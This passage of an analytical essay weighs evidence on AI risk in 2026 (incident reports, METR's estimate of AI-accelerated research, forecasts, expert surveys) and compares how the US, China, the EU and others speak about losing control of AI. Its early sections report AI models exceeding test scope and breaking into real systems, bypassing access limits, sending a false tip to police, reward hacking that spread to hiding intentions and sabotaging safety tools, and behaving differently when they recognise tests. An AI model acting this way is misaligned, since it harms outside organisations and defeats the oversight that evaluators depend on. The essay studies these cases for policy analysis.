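Another Anthropic experiment, published in November 2025, bears more directly on the argument about training. Researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development, and it learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score through an unintended shortcut. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do so. Thorstad's point that a slight misalignment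 need not matter is harder to rely on if cheating at programming can lead to dishonesty elsewhere. However, the researchers did notice the problem, and the model was not a product.

### Unintended actions on real systems

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported misconduct by Claude Mythos 5 that had effects outside the test environment. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as they normally did, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model exceeded the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere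 from about 11% to 35%, and it applies only to this kind of test.

Rates look much lower across a wider range of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts (records of a model's work) and found no further case as severe. This is fairly reassuring, although many of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do such harm. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases, and Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged.

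Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) suggests that the models were focused on completing their assigned tests and had no independent goals. One model stopped attacking a system after noticing that the system was unrelated to the exercise. Axios's reading is fair, but an AI system can be dangerous without independent goals, as Omohundro's chess robot would be even if its only goal were to play chess.

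On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its evaluations and its staff's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting data behind an access restriction or a fee, and evading limits on Claude's own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, described in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

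Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. It also briefed the White House and notified the agencies. But the company itself chose the categories and graded the severity, and it withheld the organisations' names, partly to protect them. It did not give the total number of comparable tasks, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such behaviour occurs. The cases show that a model on sale to the public will sometimes bypass a restriction when it could have stopped and asked.

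Anthropic's response gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect engineers to catch such failures early and limit what AI systems can do. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In August it had already introduced an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). These fixes do not show whether such measures would work against a system clever enough to notice the monitor and wait.

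### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR agreed that the risk was low but was concerned that this awareness could weaken the assessments and that some misconduct might have gone undetected.

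Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of its tests, evaluators will measure a 5% rate of misconduct. If its successor recognises 90% of them, evaluators will measure 1%, even though it behaves no differently in the real world. A falling rate could therefore mean that training is working or that models are recognising more of the tests.

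Recognising a test also weakens some of the alarming results, because a model that infers the company and the executive are probably invented may be role-playing. Models can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. In the four break-ins, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but the break-ins affected real organisations.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research. Between August and October 2026, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure whether this was happening. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's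 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

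Including models from all developers brings the estimate down to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration is not real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain and that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

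The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That is a serious gap, because an intelligence explosion depends on whether research runs into such bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that anyone looking only at publicly released models could argue for one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

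If the doubling is real, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute contributes growth at a rate *c* and algorithms at a rate *m*, the total rate is *c* + *m*. To double the total without speeding up compute, algorithms must improve at a rate of *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times their old rate. That is 2.5 times if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and 3 times if they contributed equally.

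Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of the researchers' work, so two to three times faster progress takes four to nine times the work. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times, which seems consistent with that estimate. But METR (2026) warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI is helping them.

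Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises the policy, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and research automation is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

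METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the securities filing for its planned sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The admission deserves some weight because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors, although investors may also like to hear about rapid progress.

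Even a precise figure would describe only one company and tasks with a clear measure of success. It would not show that AI can choose good research questions, or that the pace will keep rising. Measurement may also get worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on publicly available models, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

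### When superintelligence might arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

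Later that month, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, debated Kokotajlo in an episode that Patel hosted and summarised (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, forecast one of the shortest waits, as Mowshowitz reports (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). The forecasts concern different events, so their dates are not directly comparable.

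| Forecaster | Event | Estimate, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
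| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and Christiano assumes no deliberate slowdown at all. Such a slowdown could therefore make their dates wrong even if they judged the technology correctly.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. They also used their existing computer model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's findings, which gave a median of February 2027. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the futures had AI speeding up progress as much as METR's findings implied by November, so this earliest date rests on a small share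 of the simulations. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model went wrong and that they don't yet know why.

Their record gives some reason for caution in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their old scenario predicted. They later revised that figure to about 75%. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed, but less than three months later they moved them sharply. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but a government planning over ten years would be unwise to treat any of these dates as settled.

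The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives AI's progress in fields with checkable answers as a main reason, but also cites METR. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment their biggest source. When several forecasters give an official the same warning, they may therefore be relying on the same investigation.

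### What AI researchers expect

Surveys reach many more people, but they go out of date. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, still relied on a survey from 2023. They report that 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that, if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at all tasks, the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

Katja Grace and colleagues published the full results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents were about 15% of the researchers contacted, and their median probability for that outcome was 5%. The survey also asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median was again 5%. A different group, asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it, gave a median of 10%. Losing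 control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Most respondents probably had no firm number in mind, so the question that described a more vivid scenario drew higher estimates.

The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction was not a fringe view among AI researchers in 2023, but poor evidence of the actual risk. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at predicting what will happen to civilisation, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey also predates every experiment and measurement described above.

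Individual experts often give higher figures. Scher and colleagues report that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10–25%. Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. These people have thought about the question far longer than most survey respondents, but they are well known partly because of their views on it, so an average of their estimates would not represent expert opinion.

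### Why careful readers disagree

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed less than their reputations would suggest. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20% and Kokotajlo put it at over 50%, but Patel reports that neither thought the gap was huge and that both thought the world needed a serious plan in either case. Since 20% is odds of one to four, evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an intelligence explosion as in one that isn't would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%. METR's assessment might be that strong for someone who trusts the redacted material, and much weaker for someone who relies on the range of 1.1 to 2.9.

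Behaviour is harder to agree on, and Patel names it as another crux of the debate. Current AI systems mostly seem nice, but the two men disagreed about how well this predicts the way much more powerful ones would treat people. Suppose a new model passes all its safety tests. A reader who thinks training works would have given this perhaps a 95% chance, and one who thinks training teaches models to hide their goals perhaps 90%. Someone who thought hidden goals were 10% likely should lower that to about 9.5%, and someone who started at 60% should end at about 59%, so they still disagree even though both have reasoned correctly.

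To help decide between the two views, new evidence would have to be much more likely if one were true than if the other were. A reliable way to read a model's goals from its internals would help, as would tests that models could not tell from real work. On the pace of progress, a government may be able to demand the redacted material, which the public cannot do. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The material might not settle the matter, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A subpoena would also inform only the US government. The Chinese government would have to trust the American account or rely on its own companies and spies, so the two governments could reach the same belief without either knowing what had convinced the other.

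## What governments have said about the danger

Officials' public statements are the easiest evidence to get of what another government believes, but they are weak evidence, because a government can warn about AI without giving anything up. A statement is more informative when the speaker can commit the state, when it mentions loss of control and not just "risk", and when it comes with a promise to give up something valuable. Neither the United States nor China has made statements like this. The European Union has, but few companies there build frontier models.

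### The summit declarations

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week earlier, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence. He thought this unlikely, but few serving heads of government have described the danger so plainly.

The Bletchley Declaration is vaguer. Its signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase could describe anything from a minor error, such as booking the wrong flight, to a system escaping its developers' control. The United States and China both signed, but the signatories promised little beyond research and more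 meetings.

Ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 counted AI that could "evade human oversight" among the severe risks, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. China took part but did not sign the statement. The joint statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use. It contained no thresholds and did not mention loss of control.

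The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, while the British government found the text unclear on global governance and inadequate on national security. So a refusal to sign is poor evidence that a government doubts the danger.

More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. They called for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust", made no binding commitments, and did not mention that people might lose control of it.

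| Summit | United States | China | United Kingdom | Loss of control in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Yes, as "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Yes, as AI that evades oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |

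The Bletchley Declaration is the only summit text in which the United States and China both acknowledged a problem of control. President Biden's administration signed it for the United States. The omission of this problem from later texts may reflect the hosts' choices more than the signatories' views, since a host that wants many signatures will choose subjects that many governments care about.

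People at the New Delhi summit still discussed superintelligence. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a side session at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a slowdown in the race to build it. The panel included ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, as well as Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Cormann wanted developers to report incidents in a common format, and doubted that any single measure would be enough.

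### The United States

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international organisations to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide. At the same meeting, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for a global consensus that would keep AI under human control at all times and warned about terrorists and autonomous weapons, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI.

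Kratsios was speaking for the administration, so his statement carries authority. But it is about who should govern AI, and a government could share his view and still think the technology extremely dangerous. The administration also does not reject every international arrangement. Later in 2025, AI Safety in China noted that Trump and a senior State Department official had both backed using AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

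The most concrete American promises so far are domestic. On 29 September 2026, the day he ordered agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence", Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by the end of January.

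The accord suggests that the Trump administration sees some danger in AI. But auditors can check a company's defences against hackers as well as its precautions against misaligned AI, so the accord doesn't show which danger Trump has in mind. China also has little reason to rely on the companies' promises, because they were made to the American government.

Trump addressed the subject again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he wanted the risks managed carefully but would resist measures that stifled the technology. He called it "almost completely good" and did not say what the "bad elements" were.

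IANS, using reports from the White House press pool, quoted Trump as saying, "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a report from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, differs on one important word, saying he opposed "globalist" rather than "robust" regulation.

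If Trump said "robust", he was objecting to strict American laws as well as international ones. He seems more likely to have said "globalist", because that fits Kratsios's speech and the accord of seven weeks earlier. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also took him to mean global rules. In both versions, he went on to oppose "anything" that would control and stifle the technology, which is broad enough to cover a treaty limiting superintelligence. But the next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on some joint guardrails, so he evidently allows exceptions.

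Of the four dangers, Trump has been clearest about domination by a rival, notably in his speech to the United Nations. His remarks about being careful might refer to loss of control, but a foreign government would be rash to assume that they do.

### China's leaders and their advisers

China's president has spoken of "loss of control" of AI, though what he meant is uncertain. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries must ensure AI "is always under human control" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Nine days earlier, he had described AI to China's scientists as an increasingly apparent double-edged sword. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from worrying that AI might go wrong to worrying that it is going wrong.

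In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) traces the phrase about human control to a 2021 ethics document from a government advisory committee. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, identifies the speech as Xi's first known use of "loss of control" about AI specifically. He had used it in January about future technologies in general.

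Both phrases have several meanings in Chinese policy. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s officials used "controllable" to mean roughly that the Chinese state controlled AI technology and its supply. From the early 2020s some documents explicitly discussed humans losing control, and engineers also use the term for industrial equipment. Xi's reference to "inherent" risks is a better clue, because an official Chinese framework of 2025 uses that word for flaws in models and algorithms themselves rather than harm from their use. Arcesati thinks Xi may be more worried about unpredictable behaviour, but is unsure whether China's leaders share the fear of misalignment common among Western safety researchers.

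Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a less flattering explanation in the same DigiChina forum. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that these models are near the frontier, China has a reason to show foreign governments and customers that it takes their concerns seriously. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere. It could easily be sincere as well as strategic, since the same progress gives China a reputation to protect and more dangerous systems to worry about.

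In Shanghai, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but he did not offer to limit Chinese AI development. In the same passage as his call for human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which Sheehan reads as a dig at the United States.

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six main risks of AI in September, including one to the security of China's political regime. A ruling party could lose power to opponents who use AI well, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (Thorbecke, The Straits Times, 2026) argues that Beijing is more immediately worried about people using AI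 to tear society apart, and notes that China dismissed that month's American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering". But *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), from the same newspaper, reports that Chinese policymakers are preparing for some of the same risks.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, also ranked AI dangers by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to AI Safety in China's summary of the report, CAICT rated loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority, because it would be extremely severe but was unlikely soon. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring, and by its reasoning, the priority could rise as AI improves. The ranking is a year old, and models have improved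 a lot since then.

Xi's call for "emergency response systems" may have less to do with runaway AI than it sounds. China's first guidelines on AI emergency response, issued by the standards committee TC260 in September 2025, cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Their most serious category includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines, but suggests that the reporting channels and response teams could one day be used for it.

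### The *Qiushi* articles

The strongest warning from an official Chinese outlet appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. This warning combines Good's intelligence explosion with misalignment and extinction, and it is more specific than anything Trump or Kratsios has said.

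Readers disagree about how much authority the sentence carries. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who annotated Xi's speech, considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A more cautious reading is that it expresses the journal's own view and doesn't signal a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress in AI, which would make the sentence less of an endorsement of Good's argument, though it would still refer to a threat to human survival.

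Most of the details support the cautious reading. The byline gives a name but no office. The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after longer passages on faked recordings of politicians, AI attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could speed up a conflict. Qing Yuan proposes safety red lines but doesn't say what they are, and doesn't call for slower development. Qing Yuan also suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which are worthwhile but would not restrain a superintelligence.

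The journal's website reissued the text in parts on 27 November. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeats the survival warning word for word. The repetition is not independent support for the warning, but editors who regretted the sentence could have cut it. Another part, Qiushi's *全球人工智能治理体系存在哪些短板* (2026), blames export controls and exclusive groups of countries for destroying trust and obstructing joint risk assessment. It names no country, but the United States is the obvious target. A suspicious American official could therefore dismiss the whole essay as an argument for selling China more chips. The essay would then do little to convince Washington that Beijing is worried, even if its warning about human survival is sincere.

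The warning has nevertheless moved closer to China's leadership. In November 2025 a similar phrase, about risks to "even human survival", appeared in a report from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. Around the same time, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the central government should have legal power to suspend the development of AI that posed existential risks. AI Safety in China judged then that experts, not political leaders, were driving this discussion. A year later the Party's journal was printing the warning, so ambitious officials at least know they can safely repeat it, though Xi himself has not done so.

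### Access and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional proposal, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is aimed at a different problem. Its purpose, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), is to help countries of the Global South develop AI faster and catch up. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 (Geopolitechs, 2025), and it was founded in Shanghai a year later. Chen Zhimin (2026), in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, an essay in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, describes it as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, open to all states and complementary to the United Nations. Its planned work does include governance rules, along with technical standards and joint research.

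Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China also sees a commercial motive. In the DigiChina forum, she calls WAICO a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She expects the offer to attract more interest than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, but wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced. Sheehan suspects that China's weaker economy will limit how much help it provides. WAICO might eventually host talks about loss of control, but it would be awkward to negotiate a halt in a body whose members joined to get more AI.

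Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the venture capital. For a government with no frontier developer, the immediate danger is exclusion from a technology that others already use to grow richer. A global limit on advanced AI may look to it like an attempt by the richest countries to keep others from catching up. Xi addressed that fear in Shanghai when he warned against "new historical injustice".

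India, which hosted the New Delhi summit, takes a similar view. Its government's AI guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as a guiding principle, and it made wider access to AI a central theme of the summit. Indian officials may still think loss of control is possible. But India has hundreds of millions of people who could benefit now from better medical advice or schooling, and no Indian company is close to building superintelligence, so restraint by India would reduce the danger very little.

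Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, told the New Delhi side session that small states cannot dictate rules for AI that comes from elsewhere, but can still turn scientific findings into policy. She compared this to setting safe distances between aircraft, which takes long research and testing. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, described a safety network among South-East Asian countries and warned that standards are not put into practice without an agency to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank added that developing countries need help early enough to build safety into their systems from the start, according to Digital Watch's record of the session. These are practical requests from officials who take safety seriously, but they concern AI that countries buy and use, and only the countries that build frontier models could halt the race to superintelligence.

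### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone furthest in turning concern about control into law. Its AI Act of 2024 repeats Bletchley's phrase about unintended issues of control and places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

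Developers may decline to sign the code, but the Act still binds them, and the Commission can fine those that break its rules, including American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. The Act doesn't cover military AI, and it gives Europe little power over a model that a company uses only in a laboratory abroad. European officials have thus made a demanding commitment on loss of control, but other governments have authority over the companies most likely to cause it.

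Britain has chosen to build expertise rather than legislate. It set up the first state institute for testing frontier models, whose work includes the Mythos 5 test that spilled into real systems. In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised crime and national security. The institute still studies loss of control. Other governments can probably learn more about the danger from its reports than from any ministerial speech, because the reports describe what models did.

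### Testing rules as evidence of agreement

Governments that disagree in speeches may still agree in their rules. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, finds that four concerns recur across political systems: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The European code lists nearly the same risks. The piece says "nobody disputes" these risks, but acknowledges that the risk of losing control is the most debated.

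Some of the rules also use similar compute thresholds. GCSP reports that South Korea's AI law uses about 10²⁶ operations of training compute as a reference point, alongside a system's capability and effect on society. TC260 in China defines a tier of advanced systems near the same figure, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar threshold. Europe's figure is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face extra duties there but fall below the South Korean threshold. The most capable models tend to exceed both figures, which makes the difference less important.

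Testing before release is the most widely supported practice. Trump's executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before its release. The scheme focuses on cybersecurity and rules out compulsory licences. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, increases scrutiny as a model's capabilities pass set levels. California and New York also require developers to report incidents. California's law covers some events involving loss of control, and New York's gives developers about 72 hours to report them.

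This list is less impressive on inspection because it mixes binding laws with a voluntary scheme, a draft bill, a laboratory's framework and a company's policy. Only the laws commit a state. Two governments that require "safety tests" can also mean different things by the term. CAICT itself observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A model that declined to criticise the Communist Party might do well on many of the Chinese tests and still resist being switched off. Governments could end up with common wording in their regulations, as they did at Bletchley, while still testing for different things.

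The agreement looks much firmer on misuse. AI Safety in China reports that when CAICT tested 15 open-source Chinese coding models, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts at one type of task. Both the test and the concern would be familiar to an American official. Governments can also learn something about loss of control from such tests, because hacking would help a system that tried to escape. They can run the tests without believing that any system will ever try.

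Tests before release can come after a company has already used the model internally for months. An intelligence explosion would probably begin during that internal use, so a rule that takes effect at release would come too late. Rules on internal use would be stronger evidence that a government fears loss of control, because fear of misuse by the public cannot explain them.

The table gives the main positions as of early December 2026.

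| Government | Danger its officials stress | Loss of control | Main commitments | International rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A rival's victory; cyberattacks | Vague remarks from Trump | Voluntary testing; company audits | Rejects central control |
| China | Threats to political and social order; misuse | Xi names it without defining it; *Qiushi* warns of a threat to human survival | Human control in principle; training and technology for developing countries | Wants a large UN role; rejects a slowdown |
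| European Union | Several, including misuse | Named in its code of practice | Binding duties on developers | Favours common rules |
| United Kingdom | Crime and national security | Sunak named it in 2023; state institute studies it | Government testing of frontier models | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, not Paris |
| India | Exclusion from AI's benefits | Absent from the New Delhi declaration | Guidelines that favour innovation | Wants wider access |
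| Singapore and Malaysia | Unsafe AI from abroad | Secondary to practical safety | Research on testing; regional safety network | Favour shared standards |

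## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

In 2026, American and Chinese leaders had three chances to find out whether their governments believed each other, at summits in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Speeches and national rules could not show this, even where both governments used the same words. Their officials also held at least one session on AI. By early December, the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American side also reported a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which does not appear in China's published record. Neither government announced any limit on building more capable AI.

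### How the talks restarted

The two governments had held talks on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. If so, China could count holding the meeting as a success in itself.

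Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, describes this as the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI. The Geneva channel ended with the change of US president, and Asia Society mainly blames how the channel was staffed.

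The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the channel until Anthropic released its Mythos model. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm over Mythos in both capitals prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. This is some of the year's better evidence of mutual belief, because both governments apparently reacted to what a model could do rather than to a diplomatic timetable. But their fears may have differed, with one government worried about losing control of such a model and the other about a rival using it.

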